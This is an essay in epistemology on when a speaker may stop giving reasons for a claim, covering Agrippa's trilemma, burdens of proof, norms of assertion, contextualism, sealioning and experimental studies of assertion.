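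This is a good argument for exempting a small number of claims, but it doesn't help Ruth much, because anyone can understand a doubt about whether a train operator is reliable. It may not help Hanna either, since many people wrongly think that Australia's capital is Sydney, and we can still understand them. Wittgenstein also holds that if someone *knows* something, the question of how he knows it must have an answer. That is partly why he objects to Moore's saying that he knows he has hands. By treating this as something he knows, Moore accepts that the sceptic's question is a proper one.

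Austin and Wittgenstein are both discussing doubts, but people often ask for reasons without having any doubt. A student who completely believes a theorem may still ask her teacher for the proof, and she doesn't need a ground for doubting the theorem to do so. A foundationalist can reply that nobody has called the theorem into question, so a teacher who has forgotten the proof has nothing to retract. That seems right, so the model only has to deal with people who ask for reasons because they are withholding belief, as Paul seems to be.

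### Having reasons and handing them over

According to Conee's review of Jonathan Adler's *Belief's Own Ethics* (2002), Adler thought it impossible to hold a belief with full awareness while regarding one's reasons for it as inadequate. Rescorla's *Shifting the Burden of Proof?* (2009) lists Adler, along with Brandom, Leite and Williams, among the philosophers who think that a mere challenge doesn't always oblige a speaker to defend her claim. These views are compatible, since a person may need good reasons for a claim without having to produce them whenever somebody asks.

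Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2013), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, build a theory on this distinction. They say a person has an *attitudinal* burden when she must have enough evidence for her position, and a *dialectical* burden when she must provide it to others in a discussion. If someone remarks that dinosaurs are extinct, a listener normally shouldn't ask for evidence. But if the listener denies it, the speaker can reasonably ask him why. She needs evidence just as much as he does, but he has more explaining to do because people are trying to reason together efficiently, and going over what nearly everyone accepts would waste their time.

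Aijaz and colleagues use the distinction to settle a dispute about how common one-sided burdens are. Dare and Kingsbury argue in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008) that these burdens are exceptional, and that the clear cases are in law and formal debate, which don't aim directly at truth. In general, they say, everyone in a reasoned discussion has to give reasons for what they claim. Aijaz and colleagues agree if this means everyone needs to *have* reasons, but they think one-sided duties to *provide* reasons are common, even when people care only about the truth.

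This still doesn't tell a speaker when she can stop. Leite tries to answer that with an example that Perrine quotes. A woman comes out of her study and says that her sister is unhappy with her job. Her spouse asks why she thinks so, and she replies that her mother just told her so on the phone. Her spouse then asks, "Why do you think it was your mother?" The first question is sensible, but the second is ridiculous. Leite's explanation is that a speaker may stop at a claim if she correctly and responsibly takes there to be no reason to doubt it. The word "correctly" makes this demanding, because there must actually be no reason for doubt, not just none that she knows of.

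Perrine objects that far too many claims pass this test. In any normal version of the story, there is also no reason to doubt that the sister is unhappy, so by Leite's rule the woman could have refused to answer the first question. Perrine adds the example of someone who has carefully studied his home state's property tax law and correctly concludes that houses built between 1962 and 1975 don't qualify for certain tax breaks. If he tells this to a friend who is filling in a tax return, the friend can obviously ask why he thinks so, even though there is no reason to doubt his conclusion.

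Perrine is right about this, but the examples suggest a better explanation. The friend doesn't know how the speaker found out about the tax law and would learn something useful from the answer. The spouse already knows how people recognise their mothers on the phone. "Why think the sky is blue by day?" seems pointless for the same reason, since the person asking has seen the sky as often as anyone, though a person blind from birth could sensibly ask it. If this explanation is right, a claim is exempt from bare challenges because of what the listener already knows or has seen, and the same claim may need defending to somebody else.

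Nobody has found a good rule for assigning the burden of proof that depends only on the claim. Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, considers rules based on form, degree of belief and consequences, and concludes that none of them helps on close inspection.

### Are default entitlements just assumptions?

Cíntora and Ornelas think Williams has only renamed the sceptic's mode of hypothesis, and that his "default entitlement" is a euphemism for an arbitrary stipulation. Williams says people are entitled to rely on their eyesight unless someone gives them a reason not to. Cíntora and Ornelas reply that this assumes eyesight is reliable without giving any positive reason to believe it, and that passing the burden of proof to an opponent does not justify one's own claim.

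They are right that a default entitlement isn't evidence, just as a court that acquits someone because the prosecution had no case hasn't discovered that he is innocent. But Williams distinguishes believing responsibly from having adequate grounds, which for him is mainly a matter of reliability. Ruth is entitled to rely on her eyesight, so she isn't irresponsible when she reads a timetable without first testing her eyes. Whether her belief is well grounded depends on how well she can see. The objection does succeed against anyone who hopes to *prove* that eyesight is reliable by pointing out that nobody has challenged it.

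Another of their objections is harder to answer. Williams says that challenges must be reasonable and relevant, but a community could protect any belief by dismissing every objection to it as unreasonable or irrelevant. Cíntora and Ornelas imagine a community of "scientific creationists" who dismiss challenges to their account of the origin of life as absurd or heretical. Williams can reply, surely correctly, that these people are wrong about which challenges are reasonable, but the default and challenge model doesn't explain why they are wrong or give them any way to find out.

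Cíntora and Ornelas are less successful in trying to show that the model misdescribes ordinary practice. They borrow an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright. A woman in a drug trial knows that half the participants took a pill that inverts their colour vision, while the others took a placebo. She sees a wall that looks red. She has no more reason to think she took the drug than the placebo, but she clearly shouldn't conclude that the wall is red. Cíntora and Ornelas infer that having no evidence at all about one's colour vision should be just as damaging. But the woman knows there is a 50% chance that her colour vision is inverted. Williams can count this as a positive reason to distrust it, and someone who has never thought about her colour vision has no such reason.

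They also argue that some claims must be beyond challenge. The claim that every claim is open to criticism implies a second claim, that the first is itself open to criticism. Anyone who disproved the second claim would also disprove the first. But disproving the first is a way of criticising it, so the second would be true after all. Nobody can disprove the second claim, then, so at least one claim isn't open to criticism. This would trouble someone who held that any claim could in principle be refuted. Williams needs only the weaker view that a speaker loses her default entitlement if a good reason for doubt turns up.

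Cíntora and Ornelas themselves conclude that people have to rely on some things they can't justify, possibly including basic rules of inference and the reliability of their sources of knowledge. They recommend that people act on these while suspending judgement about whether they are true. So they stop giving reasons at much the same places as Williams does, but they disagree with him about whether people can claim to know anything on that basis.

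### Rescorla and the pianist

Egalitarians don't have to decide which claims are exempt, but they seem to face a worse problem. If a speaker must defend every challenged claim, and can do so only by making further claims, she may never finish. Rescorla argues that this isn't worrying. As Rhode reports, egalitarianism requires a speaker to defend only the claims that someone actually challenges, so the regress starts only if she meets a questioner who never gives up. Few people are like that, and Rescorla says that a speaker who meets one learns "the unfortunate fact that there is simply no reasoning with some people".

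It also does not follow that Ruth's beliefs are unjustified. Rescorla combines egalitarianism with the view that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. Ruth's belief that it is raining might rest on what she sees, but, as Bronner remarks, nobody can give their perceptual states to someone else. Her experience can therefore end the regress of justification even if Paul keeps asking questions. According to Cíntora and Ornelas, Rescorla thinks that Williams ruled out bare challenges because he failed to distinguish ending the regress from ending the questions. An egalitarian can therefore accept that Ruth will never satisfy Paul and still reject line 7 of the sceptic's argument.

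Rescorla illustrates his view with a story that Bronner quotes about the pianist Edward Steuermann. After a concert, a man told Steuermann that he had written an essay to show why nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. (Twelve-tone composers build their pieces from fixed orderings of all twelve notes of the scale.) Steuermann said that he did play it from memory. After a moment's silence, the man said, "You're lying." Rescorla thinks the man is ridiculous but has a temporary advantage. If Steuermann wants to continue the argument, he has to show that he can play the music from memory, because the man won't take his word for it.

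The story supports something weaker than egalitarianism. The man denies Steuermann's claim rather than just asking for reasons, and he has an essay that he thinks proves it impossible. Foundationalists also think that a speaker must respond to an argument for the other side, so they could agree that it is Steuermann's turn. Rescorla's condition, "if Steuermann wants to continue the argument", also limits what the story shows, because nobody would think that Steuermann had to take back a true statement about his own playing if he went home instead.

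Egalitarians have a stronger case about what Steuermann can do while he stays. He can't expect to refute the essay by relying on a claim that the man rejects. Similarly, Ruth can't convince Paul about the train by citing the operator's reliability if he hasn't accepted it. But she could stop using that claim in her argument with Paul without retracting it. Egalitarians say that she must defend the claim or retract it, and they haven't shown why she can't take this third option.

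On Rescorla's account, a speaker may choose her reasons according to what a particular audience accepts. Frank Zenker worries about this in *Foundations for nothing and facts for free?* (2011). According to The Non Sequitur's *OSSA Day 3*, a blogger's notes on Zenker's conference talk, the problem is that an argument can win agreement without having any connection to truth. Rhode gives "The Earth is flat" as one example of something that everyone in a community takes for granted. Two people who both believe this could discuss geography, follow all of Rescorla's rules and never learn anything. So egalitarians have the same trouble with closed communities as Williams does, although they at least require a flat-earther to answer an outsider who asks why.

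### Rhode's 110 articles

Rhode thinks that neither side has produced a good argument. Some philosophers defend privileged claims by arguing that people often have to act before they have complete information, as courts do when they presume innocence. Rhode replies that philosophy is never urgent, and quotes a philosophy professor who points out that he isn't a cardiac surgeon. Rhode also rejects the argument that egalitarianism leads to scepticism, for much the same reasons as Rescorla. Rhode says that the argument that it is just confused to demand a defence of "I feel happy" or "1 − 1 = 0" begs the question, because egalitarians deny that anything is wrong with such demands.

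That last reply is too quick. Philosophers often test a general claim against examples, and a defender can always reject the verdict on an example. If relying on the verdict anyway begged the question, nobody could ever use a counterexample against a committed opponent. Nearly everyone finds it odd to demand a defence of "I feel happy", which is some evidence against egalitarianism, even if it isn't decisive. And the argument from urgency still applies outside philosophy, as when Paul has a train to catch.

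Since Rhode finds no argument of principle, the next question is which view would be more useful for philosophers to adopt. That depends on what they are trying to do. Rhode took the third article that each of 22 leading journals published in 2006, 2008, 2010, 2012 and 2014, and classified each article's main purpose using the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton's list of seven types of dialogue. In a *persuasion* dialogue, each person tries to convince an opponent of her own position, while in an *inquiry* people work together to prove or disprove a hypothesis conclusively. Of the 110 articles, 105 (95%) were persuasion, three were inquiry and two were deliberation about what to do.

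Rhode argues that egalitarianism follows for practical purposes. A philosopher whose claim is questioned can defend it or insist that it needs no defence. If she wants to persuade her opponent, she would obviously do better to defend it, so it is no use to her that the claim is privileged. Some philosophers have questioned whether intuitions, common sense and thought experiments are good evidence, so Rhode concludes that philosophers who rely on them must now show that they are or stop using them in philosophical discussion.

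The 95% figure may partly reflect Walton's definitions. Few philosophers expect to prove anything conclusively, so an article that sincerely tries to find out whether a thesis is true will usually not count as an inquiry. Rhode also appears to have done all the classifying alone. Rhode repeated the analysis for one article from each journal and changed nothing, which shows that the judgements were consistent, but another reader might have classified the articles differently.

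But even if the figure is exactly right, Rhode's argument doesn't cover a speaker who has run out of reasons. Rhode compares defending a claim with insisting that it needs no defence, and the defence is naturally more persuasive. A speaker with no reasons left can't defend the claim. Under egalitarianism she must retract it, and retracting it won't persuade her opponent that it's true. So Rhode gives philosophers good practical advice to offer reasons while they have them, but no practical reason to retract when they don't. Rhode also limits the conclusion to analytic philosophy and makes no recommendation for other conversations, so it doesn't apply to Ruth and Paul.

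### Answering without asserting

Both sides usually assume that a speaker can defend an assertion only by making another one. If Bronner is right about the broken watch, this assumption is false, and egalitarians needn't accept endless regresses. Steuermann could answer in the same way as the man with the watch, by sitting down at the piano and playing some twelve-tone music from memory, which would be a better answer than anything he could say. Bronner points out that Rescorla mentions this possibility but still holds that speakers can defend claims only with further claims.

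Rescorla might answer that by playing, Steuermann would implicitly assert something like "I am now playing this from memory". Bronner sees no reason to believe this except to rescue the theory. People often meet a verbal commitment by acting rather than speaking. Someone who promises to return an umbrella keeps the promise by returning it and doesn't have to announce that she has.

A mathematical example causes more difficulty for Bronner's answer to Rescorla. Suppose somebody challenges a speaker's claim. Another proposition clearly entails the claim, but the speaker would rather not defend that one too. So instead of asserting it, she asks her listener to consider it, and then says that she has drawn his attention to something that makes her claim true. Bronner agrees that this would be a mere trick. He replies that pointing to something that supports a claim is only *sometimes* an adequate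 defence, and that the speaker in this example may be making an implicit assertion. That is reasonable, but it weakens his answer. If people can make implicit assertions by drawing attention to things, we need a way to tell when they do, and Bronner doesn't offer one.

Still, the watch is a convincing example. A questioner who has seen it can ask again whether it is really broken, but Bronner is right that this would raise a new challenge to the original claim rather than continue the regress. The owner of the watch would still face a challenge, however.

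### "Why is that relevant?"

Bronner concedes that questions about relevance restart the regress. Suppose someone says that it will rain tomorrow because the weatherman said so. Her friend accepts that he said so, but asks why that is relevant. She answers that he has been trained to predict the weather, and the friend asks why *that* is relevant. She can't end the questions by pointing at something, because even someone looking at a watch with no hands can ask what the missing hands have to do with its being broken.

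An egalitarian could reply that she only has to defend assertions, and that someone who holds up a watch hasn't asserted that it is relevant. Bronner mentions this reply in a footnote and thinks it goes against the spirit of egalitarianism. The reply does seem evasive when the friend asks about the weatherman, since he may really want to know whether weather forecasts are any good.

Lewis Carroll described a more extreme questioner in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). Achilles offers the Tortoise a simple argument from Euclid:

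- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) So the two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z, and he invites Achilles to make him accept it. Achilles asks him to grant a further claim, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and has Achilles write it down, but he still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles needs D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise gladly grants that too. When the narrator passes by some months later, Achilles is still writing down these claims.

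Unlike Paul and the friend who asks about the weatherman, the Tortoise accepts every premise Achilles gives him without asking for a reason to believe it. The friend learns something when told that the weatherman has been trained, because the weatherman might not have been. The Tortoise learns nothing from C or D that he couldn't have worked out from the argument itself. He still won't draw the conclusion, and Achilles can't change that by adding premises, because the Tortoise would have to draw a conclusion from those too.

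Brandom draws a similar lesson about inferences in general. According to Heyndels, Brandom holds that people must treat some inferences as correct in practice before they can state the principles behind them. For Brandom, a claim gets its meaning from what follows from it and what it follows from, so someone who refused to rely on any inference couldn't say anything meaningful, including that inferences are unjustified. People therefore can't challenge every inference at once, though they can challenge any particular one. This argument is stronger than the one Brandom gives about premises, where he says only that some challenges must be illegitimate if the regress is to stop. A sceptic would readily accept that it doesn't stop.

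Rhode considers what would happen if someone questioned every rule of inference. A philosopher couldn't defend the rules without using one of them, and if egalitarianism is correct, she can't claim they need no defence. Rhode replies that the article recommending egalitarianism only advises people on how to persuade others. Since the article doesn't try to persuade anyone, its recommendation doesn't apply to it. This may protect the article, but it doesn't help philosophers who take the advice, because they want to persuade people and may meet someone who questions every rule.

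They would do better to say that a rule of inference isn't one of their assertions. That reply seemed evasive in the weatherman's case, but it is fair here because the Tortoise isn't missing any information. Ruth can use it too. If Paul asks what the timetable has to do with the train, she can still tell him something he may not know, that the operator runs its trains to the timetable. Suppose he accepts this and that the timetable gives 23:40 for the last train, and agrees that if both are true, the train will probably leave then. If he then asks why he should think it probably will, she has no further fact about trains to give him, and even an egalitarian can let her stop.

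## Does the answer depend on the conversation?

Ruth was in a bar when she told Paul about the 23:40 train, and two reasons are more than most people would ask for there. At an inquiry into a rail accident, counsel might expect her to produce the timetable and say when she last checked it. So how well a speaker must be able to defend a claim perhaps depends on the conversation. Gerken builds this idea into a norm of assertion.

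### How much a speaker must be able to say

The norm applies in what Gerken calls a discursive conversational context, where the parties share a presupposition that anyone who asserts something without qualification can give reasons for it. In such a context, a speaker may properly assert a claim only if she bases it on enough discursive justification, which is warrant she can put into words. This justification comes in degrees, so she may have some but not enough.

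How much is enough depends on what the speaker reasonably believes about five things:

- **Alternative assertions.** Ruth could say "I think it's 23:40" instead, so she has less excuse for a flat statement that she can't support.
- **Available evidence.** If there is a timetable on the wall behind her, Paul may expect her to have looked at it.
- **Urgency.** If the train is about to leave, she has no time to collect more reasons.
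- **Stakes.** Missing the train might cost Paul a taxi fare or his job.
- **Social roles and conventions.** Paul can expect more from a station guard than from Ruth, much as players can expect more from a professional referee than from a volunteer found in the crowd.

These practical matters affect how much justification a speaker needs, but not how much she has. How much she has depends mainly on how good her reasons are, rather than how persuasive they are. A nuclear physicist can satisfy the norm with reasons her audience can't follow, while a slick politician who has only pseudo-reasons violates it even if everyone believes her.

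Gerken's norm requires much less of Ruth than line 7 of the sceptic's argument does, because she needs only a limited amount of support for her claim. In a bar, the timetable and her own journeys are more than enough, and she still has those reasons when Paul asks for a third. Hanna's "I just remember" is probably enough for a remark about Canberra, but not if she is checking the proofs of an atlas.

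The norm is less helpful when the five factors conflict. High stakes normally call for better reasons and urgency for fewer, and Gerken doesn't say how to weigh one against the other.

### Norman, an emergency and a seminar

Norman, the reliable clairvoyant who doesn't know he is one, can't give a reason for his belief that the President is in New York. Gerken thinks Norman may still be entitled to the belief but shouldn't assert it without qualification to people who expect reasons. If his clairvoyance came with a distinctive feeling, Norman could say "I sense it", but this would rarely be enough.

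Gerken then changes the example so that a great deal depends on where the President is, Norman can't get more evidence, and he has to send his message at once through a channel that carries very few words. It now seems proper for him to state flatly that the President is in New York. Perhaps nobody in such an exchange expects reasons, so the norm doesn't apply and Norman's entitlement is enough. Or perhaps he violates the norm but has an excuse, or a moral reason that outweighs it. Gerken doesn't choose between these explanations.

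The first explanation fits ordinary warnings well. If someone shouts that a bridge is giving way, the people on it don't expect her to say how she knows. The explanation fits Norman's case less well, because whoever receives his message would surely ask how he knew if the channel allowed it. He seems to be doing the right thing despite having too little to say in support of his claim.

At a philosophy seminar, by contrast, people have come to examine reasons and have time for it, so a speaker needs a lot of them. But even there Gerken allows dogmatic assertions in reply to some questions, such as a highly irrelevant one from someone without the training to contribute. His general idea is that a dogmatic assertion can be a proper response to an improper question. That is plausible, but most speakers in this position have reasons and just don't want to spend the session on them. So the example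 better supports a right to refuse to give reasons than a right to assert things without having any.

### Asserting a theory at seven out of ten

Researchers often assert theories that they can't yet establish. Greger Larson, an evolutionary biologist at Oxford, wrote with colleagues that genomics and archaeology "reveal" a dual origin for dogs, meaning that people domesticated them twice. When a journalist asked how confident he was, Larson said seven out of ten, if he was being bold. Fleisher, in *Endorsement and Assertion*, thinks Larson was nevertheless right to assert the theory. Experts at the cutting edge of a field disagree, their evidence often fits several theories, and many successful past theories turned out to be false. If researchers asserted only what they knew, they would hardly ever assert a new theory, and inquiry would lose the arguments that arise when people commit to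 rival views.

Larson has many reasons to offer but doesn't know that his theory is true. A norm that varies with the conversation might permit his assertion by setting a low standard for research. Fleisher objects that this would permit too much. Imagine that Gerry, another biologist, argues as follows:

1. If a test of fossil DNA gives a certain result, dogs were domesticated twice.
2. I ran the test, and it gave that result.
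3. So dogs were domesticated twice.

Gerry puts forward the first and third claims for her colleagues to attack. But they will rely on the second as evidence, and she shouldn't report a test result she is only 70% sure of. So Fleisher thinks one conversation can contain two kinds of assertion, governed by different norms. A researcher needs only to *endorse* a theory (Fleisher's term for the attitude of a committed advocate) to advocate it, but she has to meet a much higher standard to add to the shared evidence.

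Fleisher raises this objection against several philosophers, including Gerken in later work. The norm set out above may be able to answer it, because some of the five factors concern the particular claim. For instance, Gerry has easy access to evidence about what her own test showed, but not about what happened to dogs thousands of years ago.

Fleisher's distinction helps decide what a researcher should do when she runs out of reasons. If a colleague asks how Gerry got her result and she can't say, she should withdraw it. If he raises an objection to her theory that she can't answer, she can admit this and go on defending the theory. This is fair to colleagues, who know she is advocating a theory. But a museum visitor who reads that genomics and archaeology "reveal" a dual origin will probably think the question is settled, so he should be told about the seven out of ten.

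### Why it seems wrong to stop answering the sceptic

Gerken also uses the norm to explain why Agrippa's trilemma is so compelling. In Williams's version, an unnamed questioner asks an unnamed speaker to defend "any claim". Neither of them is short of time or has a task to finish, and nothing depends on the answer.

One might expect this to make the speaker's task easier, since so little is at stake. But Gerken points out that leaving a factor out is different from setting it low, and compares this to taking an average. Suppose four factors score 9, 7, 2 and 2, which gives an average of 5. If one of the 2s drops to 0, the average falls to 4.5. If both 2s are left out altogether, it rises to 8. Urgency usually limits how many reasons people can expect. Without it, what the speaker needs depends mostly on the aim of persuading the sceptic, and that may take an extraordinary amount of justification.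 (Gerken admits that the analogy is imperfect.)

He also has a simpler explanation. In a bar, a speaker can refuse to answer because the question has become silly. Anyone who takes part in the sceptic's dialogue has agreed to treat every question as legitimate, so she can't refuse on that ground. When she reaches a claim she can't state a reason for, she violates the norm, no matter how little the norm requires.

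If Gerken is right, people dislike the option of stopping because asserting something without reasons seems improper in that sort of conversation, not because the speaker's belief lacks warrant.

Gerken calls his case for this inconclusive. To complete it, he would have to show that the norms of conversation make at least one of the trilemma's three options seem unacceptable, and that there is no good argument against that option independent of conversation. He claims only to have given some support for the first point. Zalabardo's version of the regress threatens the second, since it starts from assumptions about warrant and involves no questioner. So Gerken offers a good explanation of why Williams's dialogue is persuasive, but people who worry about Zalabardo's argument still need a theory of how warrant begins.

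Some philosophers would reject the separation between warranted belief and defensible assertion. *Disagreement, Skepticism, and the Dialectical Conception of Justification* argues that justification is dialectical and that knowledge requires such justification. The article accepts that this leads to scepticism wherever controversy is widespread, as in philosophy and politics. That is a serious drawback, though it wouldn't affect Ruth, because train times are not controversial.

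### Can a question change what a speaker knows?

For Gerken, the conversation affects what a speaker may assert. Contextualists about knowledge hold that it also affects whether it is true to say that she *knows*. In *Non-ideal Epistemic Contextualism*, Tuckwell (2021) adapts an example from Keith DeRose. A woman who has visited her bank on a Saturday says she knows that it opens on Saturdays, and her friend agrees. In a second version, the friend points out that banks can change their hours and says, "You don't know that." The woman's claim in the first version and the friend's denial in the second both seem true, although the woman has the same evidence in each. A contextualist says that both are true, because the friend's denial comes after he has raised the standard for "knows".

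Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, gives a precise account of how this might work. A person knows a claim if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which the claim is false, except those that the people discussing her are properly ignoring. He compares this to saying in a pub that every glass is empty, which can be true even if there are full glasses in other pubs. Her evidence eliminates a possibility if her experiences or memories would have been different in it. Ruth's memory of reading 23:40 eliminates the possibility that she remembers reading 23:10. It doesn't eliminate a misprint, but people talking about trains usually ignore misprints.

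Lewis says they can't properly ignore what is actually the case, so if there is a misprint, Ruth doesn't know when the train leaves. But he doesn't require that she can state her reasons. He thinks people can forget their reasons for believing something and still know it, which helps Hanna's case.

Lewis's Rule of Attention lets a questioner change what people can truly be said to know by raising a possibility. If people are attending to a possibility, they aren't ignoring it, so they can't be properly ignoring it. Once Paul says "What if it's a misprint?", nobody in the conversation can truly say that Ruth knows when the train leaves, at least until they stop thinking about misprints. Lewis uses this to explain why sceptical arguments seem irresistible to people who otherwise think they know a great deal. On his account, the sceptic is right during the argument, but people have knowledge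 again once they stop attending to the possibilities the sceptic raised.

This explanation is elegant but fits badly with the knowledge norm. If Ruth may assert only what she can truly say she knows, Paul could make it improper for her to repeat her claim just by mentioning a possible misprint, even if he had no evidence of one and she had no reason to be less confident. A question like "Why think that?" doesn't have this effect because it doesn't mention a particular way she might be wrong, but Paul could easily add one.

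Lewis saw part of the problem. He asks whether "resistance is useless" against a person who keeps bringing up such possibilities, and admits that it may be while that person is around. Sometimes everyone would prefer to forget the possibility, as when somebody suspects the butler because of a criminal record that turns out to be the previous butler's. They can then talk as if they were ignoring it until they really are. The harder case is a defence lawyer who draws the jury's attention to something far-fetched. The jurors may try to ignore it, and Lewis says that while they are trying, there may be no definite answer to whether they know the accused is guilty. He adds that it matters more to them how confident they should be and whether to convict. Similarly, Paul needs to decide when to leave for the station, and he can do that without settling whether Ruth "knows".

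*Keith DeRose, on Single Scoreboard Semantics* (2023), a blog post about DeRose's work, describes several proposals he considers for conversations in which two speakers insist on different standards for knowledge. On one, the "scoreboard" that records the standard "explodes", and neither speaker says anything true or false about who knows. On another, a third party arbitrates. On DeRose's gap view, "Ruth knows" is true if Ruth meets both speakers' standards, false if she meets neither, and otherwise neither true nor false. So if one speaker, Paul, demands an absurdly high standard, he can stop "Ruth knows" from being true but can't make it false. Tuckwell argues that this leaves the gap view open to trolling.

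Tuckwell also notes that not everybody has this power. Suppose Donald says that he knows something, and Kamala asks whether he can rule out an alternative. If he and his friends don't take her seriously, he can repeat his claim without answering her. According to *The Politics of Relevant Alternatives*, people who take some groups' doubts more seriously than others' make it harder for members of some groups to be credited with knowledge. Tuckwell suggests two repairs, without fully endorsing either. One is to stop people with vicious motives from affecting the standard. The other is to let the standard depend on what is morally at stake, and not on what anyone says. The second seems more promising, because it would be strange if Paul's character affected whether Ruth knows when a train leaves. McKenna (2014), in *Normative scorekeeping*, likewise thinks that contextualists are wrong to focus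 on which possibilities of error someone has made salient.

The problem remains even if we reject contextualism. Grindrod (2022), in *Wrongful ways to raise the epistemic standard*, assumes only that what people convey by saying that someone knows something can vary with the context. Even on that assumption alone, a climate change denier can try to shut down inquiry by demanding a higher standard of proof. Whichever theory of "knows" is right, people need a way to tell when they can reasonably refuse such a demand.

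### Sea lions

In 2014 the cartoonist David Malki drew a woman who remarks that she could do without sea lions. A sea lion overhears her and politely asks for evidence of anything bad a sea lion has ever done to her. He follows her home and keeps asking while she tries to eat breakfast and sleep. People now use "sealioning" for persistent and apparently reasonable demands for evidence that wear the target down. The word was applied to some of the messages that women in the video game industry received during Gamergate, an online harassment campaign that also took place in 2014.

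Claeys (2024), in *Just Asking! On "Friendly" Forms of Harassment*, identifies two goals of sealioning, which are to stop the target from getting on with anything else and to undermine her authority. She has no good way to respond. If she answers, she uses up her time and may eventually lose her temper, which makes her look unreasonable. If she refuses, onlookers may conclude that she has no answer. They would usually be wrong, because people with excellent reasons also get tired of repeating them.

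The journalist Jesse Singal takes the other side in *Of Course The Sea Lion Is Right*. He argues that the sea lion is mostly the good guy in the comic, because the woman has said something hateful about sea lions and he has politely asked her to support it. This is a fair defence of the sea lion's first question, but a weak defence of following her into her bedroom.

Claeys's own examples suggest that how the questioner treats the answers is a better test than politeness or persistence. A television host repeatedly asked Sachli Gholamalizad, a Belgian-Iranian actress and playwright, whether her experiences of racism were real. Claeys accepts that he meant well but still calls this sealioning, partly because he should have known more about racism before the interview. She says she wouldn't have called it harassment if he had asked one such question, listened to the answer and moved on. Gholamalizad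 had answered in detail, and a host who had listened would have asked about something she hadn't already covered, even if some readers may think "harassment" is too strong a word for a well-meant interview.

The Prindle Institute similarly describes asking in bad faith as asking without being willing to accept the answer, without wanting to learn, or in order to obscure the truth. Someone in a bar who followed Barnes's procedure for the trilemma would be unwilling to accept any answer, because the procedure supplies an objection to each one. Philosophers who have agreed to discuss scepticism can use it on one another in good faith, since they want to find out what is wrong with the argument. So far, Paul may be asking only because he wants to be sure of his train.

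A questioner's motives don't make his evidence any worse. If a troll tells Ruth that there is engineering work tonight, she has some reason to check. She may not owe *him* a reply, but Paul has heard the remark too and is still relying on her.

People can also obstruct a conversation by keeping questions out of it. Sguario (2025), in *Assertion as a Normative Act*, calls this "dialectical obstructionism" and argues that it makes answers to the excluded question harder for others to assert. One method is to lie systematically, so that others never accept what the question presupposes. A speaker who dismissed every awkward question as sealioning could keep questions out more easily, without lying about the subject.

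### Refusing to answer and saying it again

Ruth can properly refuse a question she has already answered, that has nothing to do with her claim, or that Paul asks only to annoy her. She can also refuse because she has to leave or because the answer is confidential. None of these refusals gives Paul a new reason to believe her, so he may reasonably remain in doubt. But his doubt does not determine whether she may go on making the claim.

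On Gerken's norm, that depends on what she is *able* to say. If Ruth is bored but could still cite the timetable, she has as much discursive justification after refusing as she had before. The same is true if she has already given Paul all her reasons, provided they were enough for the conversation. So she may keep saying that the train leaves at 23:40.

Refusing to answer doesn't excuse a speaker who had too few reasons to begin with. Suppose a council's engineer tells a public meeting that a bridge is safe, and a resident asks when it was last inspected. The question is relevant, the stakes are high, and it is the engineer's job to know. If he can't answer, he shouldn't declare the bridge safe again until he has found out. If he knows the date but won't give it, he may satisfy Gerken's norm, but he still hasn't done what the residents can reasonably expect of him.

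Whether a refusal was proper also matters to other people. If Ruth has only declined to answer an inappropriate challenge, on Brandom's account she has kept her authority, so Paul can still refer his sister to her. Onlookers can help protect a speaker's authority. Claeys suggests that someone in the television audience could have pointed out that Gholamalizad had already answered. A speaker who says this herself can easily sound evasive.

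Even a speaker who has done nothing wrong may have to make a weaker claim in her next conversation. Suppose the stranger with the suitcase tells Ruth that he will miss his daughter's wedding if he misses the last train. Her reasons are as good as they were when she spoke to Paul, but much more now depends on them, and the stranger has time to ring the operator. She should tell him that the timetable lists the last train at 23:40 and that he ought to check.

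## What do people do when their reasons run out?

Philosophers usually defend a norm of assertion by describing a speaker, such as Norman or Matilda, and judging whether the speaker's claim was proper. Experimenters have put similar stories to people who have no theory to defend. Psychologists have questioned people about their own judgements and choices until those people had no reasons left to give, which is closer to what Paul does to Ruth.

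### What people think a speaker needs

In 2013 John Turri told participants about Maria, who collects watches and owns too many to remember. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner. She checks her inventory, which is extremely accurate, and it lists one. Half the participants read that the inventory is right, and half that this is one of its rare mistakes. Turri asked whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch. *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion* (Graham 2023) reports that over 80% said no when the inventory was wrong, compared with 3% when it was right. Maria has the same evidence in both versions, so people seemed to require assertions to be true, as the knowledge norm does.

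But "should" is ambiguous. "You should take the earlier train" may be advice about arriving on time, without implying that any rule forbids the later one. Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann repeated Turri's experiment with 202 people and got the same result, with 89% saying no. They then asked those people why, and had half of them choose between two explanations. Of that half, 64% said that Maria would fail in her intention to tell the truth but wouldn't break a rule, while 35% said that she would also break a rule.

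Marsili and Wiegmann next changed the story so that Maria had already told her guest she had the watch. Participants now had to judge what she had done rather than advise her. Of 200 people, 155 sided with Maria, although what she said was false. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel got a similar reversal by asking whether Maria was "permitted" to say it, and about 77% said she was.

Defenders of the knowledge norm can reply that these people were excusing Maria for breaking a rule. Turri has shown that people sometimes confuse excusing a violation with denying that there was one. In one story, Doreen drives at 65 in a 55 zone because a mechanic's mistake has made her speedometer read 55. About half of his participants denied that she was doing anything incorrect. When he let them say that she had broken the rule unintentionally, over 90% did. Marsili and Wiegmann gave their 155 participants the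 same option, and 139 still said that Maria hadn't broken any rule. The excuse explanation received somewhat more support when they didn't mention "rules of conversation". In that version, 76% called her statement permissible, but about a quarter of those said that her responsibility was to tell the truth and that she had an excuse for failing.

Evidence matters more to people than truth does. Kneer and Marsili describe experiments in which Americans, Germans and Japanese all tended to accept false claims that the speaker had good evidence for, and to reject true claims that she had poor evidence for. In a study by Pozzi and Mazzarella, confident speakers lost credibility when they turned out to be right without good grounds, but not when they were wrong with good grounds. Graham thinks the experimental evidence is telling but not yet conclusive, and that seems right. The experiments favour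 the justified-belief rule, at least as an account of what most people enforce.

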